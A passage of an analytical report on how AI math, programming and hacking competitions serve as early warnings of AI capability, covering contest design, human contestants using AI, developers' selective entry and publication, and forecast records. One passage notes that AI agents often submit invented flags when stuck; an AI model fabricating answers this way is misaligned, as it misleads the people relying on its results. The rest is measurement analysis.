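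The old model must also have finished training before both contests, run in the same harness each time, and solve at least a few problems in each. A score of zero, like Claude's at PlaidCTF, gives only a lower limit on how hard the puzzles were.

Accidental changes in difficulty, such as the run of easier problems at the 2025 IMO, mostly make warnings less reliable, since they can make a contest easier or harder. Deliberate changes more often delay warnings, because some organisers now choose problems that favour people, as AtCoder's did in 2026. At that year's LakeCTF, a hacking contest at the Swiss university EPFL, one of the "less conventional challenges" was to fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with a piece of string (EPFL, 2026). Failing such a task does not show that an AI agent has become worse at hacking.

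Organisers who try to stay ahead of AI can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, describes authors who spend months on a new puzzle, only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it on the first try. If organisers keep removing whatever current models can solve, AI scores will stay low every year until a new model arrives too late for them to react. Scores will then jump, even if ability has grown smoothly.

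The number of points per puzzle can also change. Debono reports that KalmarCTF and LakeCTF gave their hardest puzzles a much larger share of the points, so that a single puzzle solved by people could decide the contest. An AI agent could solve as many puzzles as before and still fall far behind on points, so the number and difficulty of the puzzles it solved are a better record than its score.

### Different rules for AI entrants

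A change in the rules can affect a score as much as a change in the problems. Letting NVIDIA's smaller IOI model resubmit programs after seeing its marks raised its score as much as making every 2025 problem about 1.3 units easier would have in the logistic model. The conversion is inexact because the problems give partial credit.

An earlier version of Vals AI's test gave models an interactive grading tool, but the current one doesn't. Vals AI calls the two versions "not comparable" and reports their results separately. Kimi K3 averaged only 49% across the three years in the current version, although it got full marks on the 2026 problems in a more elaborate harness.

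Even identical limits can restrict people and machines differently. The Decoder reported that entrants in the IOI's 2025 AI track had the same five hours and 50 submissions as the students. But a system like NVIDIA's can write up to 1,000 programs for a problem and submit only the most promising, which no student could do in five hours. A system can therefore improve its score by using more computing power, even when submissions are limited.

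Contests also change in smaller ways. PicoCTF ran for 14 days until 2024 and has run for ten days since. The International Capture The Flag contest for students added a category of "agentic challenges" in March 2026, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), so its total scores no longer measure quite the same skills as before.

More generous rules tend to make a warning earlier, because they reveal ability that stricter rules would hide. Rerunning an old model on the new problems under the new rules corrects for changes in both, but it doesn't show which change affected the score.

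### Human contestants who use AI

By 2026, many of the people against whom Anthropic and others measured their models in hacking contests were using AI themselves.

The picoCTF records track this change over the longest period. Kearns and colleagues examined six years of results, and the table shows how the strongest teams did. The 2022 contest had more puzzles, so its points gap can't be compared directly with those from other years.

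| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th place | Share of teams ranked 6th to 50th that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams solved every puzzle and differed only in speed. The median time for the first team to solve a hard puzzle fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Weaker teams improved too. Half of the US middle- and high-school teams solved at least one hard puzzle, compared with about a fifth the year before.

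Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools contestants used, but they consider AI the most likely cause of the fast solves in 2026 and reject three other explanations. They argue convincingly that leaked flags were not the cause, because leaks usually produce a late cluster of solves among weaker teams, whereas the fast solves came from the top teams as soon as the contest opened. They also judge that the puzzles were as hard as in earlier years, which is plausible but rests mostly on the organisers' own calibration. Rerunning a 2025 model on the 2026 puzzles would test this directly.

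The paper's argument against an influx of talented newcomers as the explanation is weaker. It relies on the share of returning contestants who improved their percentile, which was 84% before AI tools were common and only 41% after 2023. Talented newcomers would also have lowered that share, because a percentile depends on how everyone else performs. The five-minute solves are better evidence of AI use, because even very talented students would struggle to work that fast.

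Other contests changed in the same way. At BSidesSF, a contest of easy to medium difficulty in San Francisco, only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025. In 2026, 16 teams solved everything. The firm Include Security reports that the puzzles had not become much easier and that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving. Its player, who came fifth competing alone in 2025, estimated that the same unaided performance would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

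The change is visible over a longer period on Hack The Box. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analysed how long it took for someone to first take full control of each of 423 practice machines released between 2017 and 2025. The times fell by about 16% a year, with the sharpest drops after language models appeared. At that rate, first solves took about a quarter as long at the end of the period as at the start.

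### How a better agent can fall in the rankings

An invented example shows how teams' use of AI can affect an AI agent's rank. A contest sets 20 equally difficult puzzles in each of two years. Between those years, teams A to D start using AI, while team E continues without it.

| Entrant | Solved in year 1 | Rank in year 1 | Solved in year 2 | Rank in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 16 | 1st | 20 | 1st |
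| Team B | 14 | 2nd | 19 | 2nd |
| Team C | 12 | 3rd | 18 | 3rd |
| Team D | 9 | 5th | 16 | 4th |
| AI agent | 10 | 4th | 15 | 5th |
| Team E | 6 | 6th | 6 | 6th |

The agent solves 50% more puzzles but falls from fourth to fifth. Its 15 solves would have put it second against the unaided teams of year 1. Someone who watched only the rank would conclude that AI was getting worse relative to people.

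At BSidesSF, Include Security's player ran Claude Code on a $100-a-month subscription, with a one-line instruction for each puzzle and occasional guidance. This setup solved almost every puzzle but, by the player's account, was far from enough to reach the top ten. Teams that solved everything were ranked by speed, and the fastest of them ran several models in parallel.

This distortion delays warnings and grows as AI spreads. Reporting the number of puzzles solved corrects it, provided a rerun has shown how the difficulty changed, but only until agents solve every puzzle.

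People's use of AI also affects estimates based on how long puzzles take people, such as Palisade's figure of about one hour. If a puzzle that once took people 40 minutes now takes them five with AI, an agent that solves it gets credit for a five-minute task. Newer estimates need times from people who worked without AI, or they will understate progress.

The field can also get weaker. If the best people leave, an AI agent's rank can rise even though the agent hasn't improved. *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), by a competitor who often finished in the top ten of major contests, describes strong teams that have stopped playing or send fewer people. It also reports that PlaidCTF no longer runs, so forecasters can't use a new edition to measure Claude's progress since it scored zero there in 2025.

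The human scores are useful in themselves, because each year thousands of contestants try publicly available AI tools on the same set of new puzzles. When ordinary school teams suddenly start solving hard puzzles, the tools they can buy have probably improved. This warning comes only after the new abilities are public, but it may still come before criminals use them widely.

### Human-only divisions

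Olympiads mostly avoid this trouble because students compete under supervision and have to solve the problems without AI, although they may have practised with it. *LiveOIBench* (2025) compares models with human contestants' official results in informatics olympiads.

Hacking contests can also enforce a ban on AI if everyone competes in one room. LakeCTF banned AI completely at its 2026 final, where ten teams competed for eight hours. The winner scored 1,843 points and the last team 657, so the scores still separated the teams. In-person supervision isn't perfect. Macaulay and colleagues describe a UK final on locked-down laptops where one competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, though the organisers caught it.

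Online bans are much harder to enforce. RITSEC, a student-run hacking contest, tried one in 2026. According to its challenges lead (sylvie.fyi, 2026), the organisers asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions and looked for invented flags, which AI agents often submit when stuck. They also wrote a few puzzles that would take a good player 20 to 30 minutes but an AI almost no time, and investigated further when a team solved one quickly.

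The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Of the world's 50 top-ranked teams, 36 took part, and only eight of those avoided disqualification. The organisers had time to check only the top of the scoreboard closely, so the remaining results probably still include many teams that used AI. Despite an unusually serious effort to remove such teams, the results were not a reliable human baseline.

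Organisers who can't enforce a ban on AI can rely on entrants' honesty, but they then have to remove the reasons to cheat. UMassCTF offered no prizes in its "Old Fashioned" division for this reason. Macaulay and colleagues found that a human-only division without prizes attracts few teams. Those teams are a poor standard for judging AI, because an agent that beats them may have beaten only people willing to compete without a prize.

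Bans also deprive forecasters of evidence, because a contest that excludes AI altogether provides no live measurement of AI ability on new problems. Two of the teams that RITSEC disqualified appeared to belong to AI developers, Anthropic and China's Z.ai. The organisers were entitled to remove them, and Anthropic said it would add safeguards against a repeat.

UMassCTF's format solves that problem because both of its divisions attempt the same puzzles. If the human division competed in a supervised room for prizes, forecasters would get new problems, an unaided human baseline and live AI results from the same weekend. But UMassCTF let people in the human division use chatbots as assistants, so the baseline would have risen as chatbots improved, even if every participant followed the rules.

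Debono proposes a different remedy, in which puzzles have no fixed solution and teams earn points by outperforming each other. In one trial, teams wrote programs to play a shooting game against rivals, and the scores separated the teams well. This could restore a meaningful ranking within a contest, but it would make years harder to compare because each team's score would depend on its opponents. An agent could improve greatly and still win no more games than the year before. A tester could correct for this by entering an unchanged copy of last year's agent alongside the new one.

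## Who enters and which results are published

AI developers usually decide which contests to enter, which system to use, and whether to publish its score. Students at the IMO can't withhold their results, because the organisers publish everyone's marks. Rerunning an old model can show whether a contest's problems have become harder, but it can't recover the score of a system whose developer didn't enter or didn't report a failure.

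### Four selection effects

Developers tend to enter when they expect to do well. They can test a system privately on past competition problems, and a poor public result is more embarrassing than an unnoticed absence. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI's team had not planned to enter the 2025 olympiad but decided to after promising results in its own tests.

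Developers also publish successes sooner than failures. OpenAI announced its gold-level score on the day of the closing ceremony. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF in April 2025, and Anthropic did not disclose this until at least 11 weeks later, in a post that also covered a contest that ended on June 26. Claude's zero at the DEF CON qualifier stayed private for at least ten weeks. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both results, since outsiders would probably never have noticed them otherwise.

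A developer can also choose the contest that suits its system. According to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the IMO emailed the company about two months before the 2025 olympiad to propose a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. That was a sensible reason, but as a result the public saw a score only for the format OpenAI had prepared for.

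Finally, observers remember the best of many entries. Suppose each AI system has a 20% chance of winning gold. The chance that at least one wins is 36% if two enter and 89% if ten enter, although no system has improved. The real increase would be smaller, because systems built on similar models tend to fail on the same problems. For some purposes, the best entry is the right one to watch. A government worried about automated hacking needs to know whether any attacker could succeed, but a company choosing a model needs to know how often that model works.

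### A steady rise that looks like a jump

Suppose a contest is held every quarter and scored out of 42, with 19 points needed for bronze, 28 for silver and 35 for gold. In the first quarter, a developer releases a system, and an outsider tests it on the contest's problems and publishes its score of 14. The system then improves by three points every quarter. The developer keeps the new versions private, tests each one on past papers, and enters the contest only when it expects gold based on those tests.

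| Quarter | Score the newest version would get | Medal it would win | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | None | 14 |
| 2 | 17 | None | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | Bronze | 14 |
| 4 | 23 | Bronze | 14 |
| 5 | 26 | Bronze | 14 |
| 6 | 29 | Silver | 14 |
| 7 | 32 | Silver | 14 |
| 8 | 35 | Gold | 35 |

In the eighth quarter, the best published score rises by 21 points, although the system has improved by only three points. It therefore appears to the public that AI has gone from no medal to gold in three months.

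The date of this jump depends on how much risk the developer accepts, and it can move by nine months with no difference in the technology. If the developer had been willing to enter with a predicted silver, the public would have seen a jump of 15 points in the sixth quarter. If it had waited for a predicted score of 38 for a safety margin, the jump would have been 24 points in the ninth.

A forecaster can avoid part of this mistake by treating the quarters without an entry as missing data. A straight line from 14 points in the first quarter to 35 in the eighth rises by three points a quarter, which is the true rate. But the forecaster can't rule out a real jump between those quarters from two scores alone. If the outsider had never published the first score, the forecaster couldn't have estimated a trend.

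Similarly, the best public model MathArena tested on the 2025 olympiad scored 13 points, while OpenAI and Google each announced 35 for unreleased models. Differences in elicitation account for some of that gap. Earlier scores from the companies' unreleased models would have shown how quickly those models had improved, but the companies had published very few.

### The announcement dispute of 2025

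In 2025 the IMO officially coordinated with AI developers for the first time. GDN Online reports that IMO judges certified the results of the companies that cooperated and asked them to publish on July 28, nine days after the closing ceremony.

Companies had to plan ahead to get this grading. Joseph Myers wrote on June 28 in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that a proper comparison with students probably required the IMO's own marking schemes, which are not public. Developers who wanted that comparison should therefore already have approached the organisers. OpenAI instead had three former medallists mark each proof, and a score counted only if all three agreed.

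OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19. Google had planned to announce its result on July 28 but published on Monday, July 21, after the organisers let the cooperating companies go ahead. Harmonic, which had also taken part, kept to the original date, according to Edwards.

People disagree about whether OpenAI behaved badly. Brown said the company had not been in touch with the IMO about its entry, and that the one organiser he told had asked it only to wait until the closing ceremony was over. A coordinator, one of the people who mark the students' work, said OpenAI had announced before the ceremony ended. OpenAI does not seem to have broken any promise, because the organisers had made their request to the cooperating companies. But it could easily have asked what those companies had agreed to.

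Nine days hardly matter to a forecaster when lead times are several months, but the hurry may have done more harm to the grading. A volunteer grader writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that employees of another AI company brought laptops to a dinner for the contestants and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains how this differs from the normal procedure, in which coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders, and consult each other to keep marks consistent.

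Both posts therefore question whether any AI result was "officially graded". Google DeepMind (2025) says IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students' work, and the IMO's president publicly confirmed the score of 35. The IMO evidently endorsed that score, but it is unclear how closely the marking followed the procedure used for students. OpenAI and Google also published their proofs, and one reader who went through three of the five solved problems thought both companies' answers would most likely have earned full marks.

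Good grading can confirm only the scores that someone announces. The coordinator complained that AI participation had no formal rules, and pointed out that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. The mathematician Terence Tao compared the situation to a team leader quietly withdrawing the whole team if none of its students finds a good solution.

### Sponsors and exhibition matches

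OpenAI sponsored the 2025 AtCoder heuristic finals, where its model publicly finished second to a human. A sponsor could try to influence the task, the rules for AI entrants or the date, but there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

The organisers also gave human contestants a reason to try hard in 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* page lists a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen for a contestant who beat OpenAI's agent and finished first, in addition to the usual first prize of one million yen. A company looking for an easy win would probably not have wanted the organisers to offer this award.

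Sponsorship probably has more influence on which abilities anyone tests in public. AI companies like to show that their models can write programs and prove theorems, so contests in those subjects can attract money and entrants. No company wants to advertise a model that is good at running scams, so a sponsored contest is unlikely to be the first to reveal that ability.

Some contests also need funding. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) put the olympiad's central sponsorship at roughly €300,000 and note that two sponsors had recently withdrawn. At those meetings, the committee discussed whether to hold an AI contest and possibly charge the companies that entered. Fees could deter university groups and small firms, whose results might differ from those of the companies with the most to advertise.

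### Who entered the 2026 mathematical olympiad

At least three companies had the IMO grade their systems in 2026. The table also includes five prominent developers that don't seem to have announced an official result.

| Developer | Official score | Score in an investor's own test |
|---|---|---|
| RedNote | 42 | Not tested |
| Huawei | 42 | Not tested |
| NVIDIA | 30 | Not tested |
| OpenAI | None known | 42 |
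| Anthropic | None known | 42 |
| Moonshot AI | None known | 42 |
| Axiom Math | None known | 42 |
| Google DeepMind | None known | Not tested |

The scores in the last column are less reliable than official marks. The Standard reports that they come from Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the problems to four models himself. Das published the scores on LinkedIn.

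RedNote and Huawei announced their scores first, within two days of the end of the olympiad. NVIDIA later published its score of 30 points. This order would fit a pattern of companies publishing their best results fastest, but NVIDIA may also have taken longer because it had a long technical paper to write.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other five developers stayed away or entered and said nothing. A list of entrants from the organisers would show which. The five may have had little to gain. Das concluded that the best AI had "moved well past IMO math", and another gold medal would have added little to the reputation of OpenAI or Google. RedNote, by contrast, was entering for the first time, and a perfect score made its little-known model famous.

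If so, the official results may increasingly come from newcomers as a contest gets easier for AI. Most of the companies with the strongest models were not official entrants in 2026, so a forecaster could not have identified the world's leading AI developers from the list of entrants.

### What laboratories know before a contest

Secrecy can also make AI look less capable than it is. A laboratory sees its internal test results before the public sees a contest score, so it learns little from the contest that it didn't already suspect. In the invented example, the developer knows it has a bronze-level system five quarters before the public sees any medal.

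OpenAI had a similar advantage in 2025, though nobody outside the company knows exactly how large it was. Scientific American (2025) reports that a three-person team began a long-shot attempt at the olympiad a few months beforehand. The team had seen encouraging test results by the time it decided to enter. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal by the end of 2025 at around 18%, according to Edwards, so the announcement was still useful news to people outside the company.

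A company may also enter a model smaller than its largest. Chen reports that RedNote entered the lightest model in a family with two larger versions. The model's perfect score therefore set a minimum for what the company's models could do.

Hiding failures and hiding unreleased models distort different conclusions, so the two effects don't cancel out. Average published scores overstate how well AI systems usually do when companies hide their failures. If companies hide unreleased models, the first published success comes after the ability first existed. A forecaster who sees a gold medal might wrongly assume both that most models could have won it and that none could have won it earlier.

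### Whether rivalry brings developers in early

AI developers don't always wait to enter until they are sure of winning, because a rival might win first. Before the 2025 olympiad, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote that developers must be weighing their chances of "pride and glory". If rivalry makes developers enter sooner, a new ability should stay hidden only briefly before it appears as a jump in competition results.

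Two results fit this argument. Google published its silver-level score in 2024, before any AI system had won gold. In 2025, OpenAI competed at AtCoder without being assured of a win, and lost. If being the first company to reach silver or second place will make news, a developer has a reason to enter before it can expect to win. In the invented example, such a developer would enter two quarters earlier.

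Claude failed at PlaidCTF, and Anthropic expected it to fail at the DEF CON qualifier eight days later, but entered it anyway to see how it handled new problems, long tasks and time pressure. Failure carried little risk because few people knew that Claude was competing. Entering quietly let Anthropic measure its model early and choose when to tell the public.

The 2025 olympiad is weaker evidence that rivalry improves early warning. OpenAI decided to enter after its tests went well, so competition with Google did not stop it from basing that decision on how it expected to do. Rivalry did speed up the announcements, since Google published a week earlier than planned after OpenAI published first. But a week is short compared with the months in which a company may have known about an ability without disclosing it.

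Rivalry also weakens once several companies have won. The leading American developers appear to be absent from the official 2026 results, which suggests that companies enter for prestige mainly while a contest is still difficult for them. Forecasters get the most evidence around the first medal.

### Registration before the contest

A developer that must register publicly before seeing the problems can't hide a failure by pretending it never entered. Someone other than the companies should also set the rules for AI, as the volunteer grader in *IMO 2025* argues.

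The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, designed an AI track for August 2026 that puts many of these ideas into practice. Under the rules in IOAI (2026), developers had to register by July 15, nearly three weeks before the first contest day. Each could enter at most three models, and only one could be an internal model that the public can't use. This limit makes it harder for a company to enter many versions and advertise only the best. People could start a run but not correct the model's answers, and entrants had to declare their tools and costs.

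Every entry receives a rank, but a model can win an award only if it is public and the jury can reproduce its result. A company can therefore show how a secret model compares with others, but it cannot win an award for a result that nobody can check.

The rules do not stop developers from running private tests before July 15 and registering only if the tests go well. The rules provide for a ranking of every entry, but not a list of developers that registered and then submitted nothing. Companies that enter a model may nominate a member of the jury, subject to approval, but the organisers keep the final say. Sponsors may enter two models free and everyone else one. Each extra model costs €25,000.

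The published scores are a bigger problem for forecasters because the organisers score each model relative to the best AI result on each task and release only its percentile. If the best model one year solved 60% of the tasks and the best model the next year solved 90%, both would rank first, and the ranking would not show the improvement. The organisers plan to publish the tasks within six weeks, so outsiders could measure progress by rerunning them.

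If companies register only when they expect to do well, a public list of entrants would give forecasters useful evidence before the contest begins. The more selective companies are about entering, the more informative the list would be. In 2025, a notice that OpenAI had entered the olympiad might well have raised the 18% estimate.

### Publishing every score and testing public models

Organisers could publish every AI entrant's full score, as they do for students. This would reveal failures that now go unreported, but it could delay entries, because a developer that can't hide a bad result may wait until it is almost certain of a good one. In the invented example, raising the entry standard from 35 to 38 points delays the first result by a quarter. Releasing only percentiles is a compromise that may persuade more companies to take part, but it would withhold the scores forecasters most need.

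Outsiders can avoid the problem by entering models themselves, because they don't need the developer's consent to publish a failure, but this only works for models that are public. If every version in the invented example had been public, an independent entrant would have recorded 17 points, then 20, then 23, and nobody would have seen a jump.

Independent testers can also be selective. Das reported 42 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 2026 olympiad, but the same model scored 35 in Cline's test, even counting the best of several attempts at each problem. The difference could come from the prompts, the harness or the grading. To make their results credible, testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, publish all of them, and have people who know the marking scheme check the proofs.

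AIMO Prize (2026) launched a contest in June in which experts grade proofs for six olympiad-style problems. Entrants may build only on three families of fully open models, which anyone can study, so secrecy is much less of a problem. These models are weaker than the best commercial systems, so the contest will probably show an ability well after a leading laboratory has it.

Forecasters would be better served if the organisers themselves entered the same few public models every year, with settings announced beforehand, alongside any systems that companies register. This would cost money and take a lot of volunteers' time. In February 2026 the president of the IOI wanted a "more proper and formal" AI contest than the one in 2025. The committee that sets the problems asked for clear requirements, and another member warned that a plan had to be ready by June. The organisers had not yet agreed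 to hold an AI contest, and the only known AI run from that August's olympiad was NVIDIA's unofficial one.

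## Forecasts based on competitions and on other evidence

Forecasters who don't follow competitions can still use fixed benchmarks, pre-release tests of models, or trend lines through past results. Competitions are worth following only if they add to this evidence. Old forecasts help show whether they do by recording what well-informed people expected before a result was known.

### Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal

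In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question about AI on which their odds differed, and chose the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold under exam time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Many others made forecasts before Google and OpenAI announced gold-level scores in July 2025.

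| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast of an AI gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Median of a public forecast | In 2043 |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% by the end of 2025 |
| November 2021 | Christiano | 8% by 2025 |
| 2022 | AI experts in a tournament | 8.6% by 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2.3% by 2025 |
| July 2022 | Median of the public forecast | In 2029 |
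| July 2024 | Median of the public forecast | In 2026 |
| About May 2025 | A researcher at OpenAI | Less than one in three for OpenAI's model in 2025 |
| Shortly before July 2025 | Greg Burnham | 70% for Google's AlphaProof in 2025 |
| July 2025 | A prediction market | 50% a week before the announcements, then about 26% |

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the series of public median forecasts. The median moved 14 years closer between July 2021 and July 2022, two years before Google's silver-level result. No AI system had yet done well at the olympiad, so other evidence must have changed people's minds.

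Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, did worse than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts for the olympiad and three static benchmarks. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were furthest off on the olympiad, but they also underestimated AI on the benchmarks.

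Burnham's 70% looks much better, but it was conditional on Google publishing a result for AlphaProof. He expected the gold to come from that system, mostly through long, uninspired proofs. It came instead from general-purpose language models, and he had thought three solved problems was a reasonable guess for those. After the announcements, he wrote that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

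Even the people who built OpenAI's model were unsure it would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei recalls that when he joined the company he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely". About two months before the contest, Noam Brown offered to bet on gold. A colleague said he would take two-to-one odds against it, but then declined because betting against the team seemed bad for morale. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes Brown as saying the result surprised many of the company's researchers. Researchers at a laboratory may know its test results before the public does, but they can't forecast much further ahead.

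### What a surprise reveals

A result may surprise forecasters for several reasons. They may have underestimated how fast AI was improving or how well the problems would suit it, or they may have doubted that a capable developer would enter. That doubt seems to explain why the prediction market's odds fell by almost half in the last week, when no developer had said it was competing.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test for AI systems, required developers to release their system openly before the exam, so he forecast whether the ability would exist, regardless of the official challenge. A later market on Polymarket, a betting site, relied on that challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize to decide whether an AI had won gold. Both required open systems, which ruled out the secret models of 2025. Struct's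 *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists the latest trades at a tenth of a cent for a "Yes" share that would pay a dollar. A market with looser terms, based on Christiano and Yudkowsky's question, resolved to yes. Some of the low odds before July 2025 may therefore have reflected doubts about the rules rather than about AI.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem, and none did by his definition. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement), in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no student managed, but failed problem 3. It also took longer than the time limit. Under a simpler rule and a looser limit, the same result would have counted against Christiano.

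He and Yudkowsky agreed beforehand how much a gold medal should count between them. The measure is the ratio of their probabilities, expressed in bits:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit for Yudkowsky}$$

One bit doubles the weight an observer gives to Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so observers could reasonably adjust by less. He also noted that the bet was weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth, because theorem-proving had hardly any trend to extend.

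### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters did better on questions about static benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict year-end scores. Most had some experience working on AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the median predictions with the results.

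*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published that February, used a formula to predict some of the same scores. They tested six methods by fitting each to older models and checking it against newer ones. The method they chose has two steps. First, they drew a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one:

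$$\text{rating} = c \times \text{release date} + d$$

Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and flattens near the maximum, as scores on most benchmarks do. In the tests on older data, this method's typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. Using an average of benchmark results instead of the rating reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but ratings were available for more models.

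| Benchmark | Median in the survey, end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (puzzles from professional hacking contests) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | No forecast | 72.6% |
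| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | No forecast | 40.7% |

The formula's figures for the first two benchmarks assume a well-built harness. With a simple one, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% and 55%. Their RE-Bench forecast was so low partly because it used results from harnesses that nobody had tuned much. They expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, and AI did so about a year earlier. They had warned that their method might be too cautious, because they fitted it mostly to models from before developers began training AI to reason at length.

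These forecasts had sizable errors, but none missed by as much as the superforecasters did on the olympiad. Each major model gets a new benchmark score, so forecasters can extend a trend. For the olympiad, they had to predict a yes-or-no outcome on an exam held once a year, with few earlier results to use.

The survey's forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, and a contest could have improved them. Epoch AI thinks that many respondents relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard and did not extend its trend. Some also expected developers to keep high hacking scores quiet. In March 2025, several AI agents solved 19 of 20 puzzles at a Hack The Box contest, which was a reason to raise the estimate. Palisade's results were public by May, with seven months of the year left. But a forecaster who gave equal weight to Claude's score of zero at PlaidCTF might have left the estimate unchanged.

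The survey's respondents were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did so. Test scores are evidently much easier to predict than their consequences, and forecasters who have a contest score must still predict those consequences.

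### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. It describes how difficult the tasks are for people, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner.

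Growth in time horizons has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's old estimate as a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

This trend would have made the 2025 gold medals less surprising. At the old rate, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have grown to an hour and a half by July, which is the average time students have per problem at the IMO. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a mathematician who noticed at the time that AI had reached this level on schedule. The match is partly luck, since METR's tasks are mostly software work and most students can't solve most olympiad problems in the time they have.

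The same reasoning, which uses the time people need for a problem to predict when AI will solve it, failed badly for a famous problem in research mathematics. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Wei estimated that a research problem takes about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem, and he called the Millennium Prize problems "very far away". A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or almost six years at the old rate and three at the new one. OpenAI resolved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, within 15 months.

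The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

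A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

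METR has added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Contests rarely include such tasks, because they need answers that judges can mark quickly and fairly.

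### How contests compare with other tests

| | Recurring contests | METR's time horizons | Static benchmarks | Government tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Usually once a year for any one contest | When METR tests a new model | At any time | Mostly around major new models |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer enters one | Sometimes, by agreement | If the developer reports a score | Sometimes, by agreement |
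| Realism | New problems, but tidy ones | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | Often short questions | Can include whole simulated networks |
| Main cost | New problems and human marking | Timing skilled people on long tasks | Low once someone has written the problems | Specialist staff and purpose-built tests |

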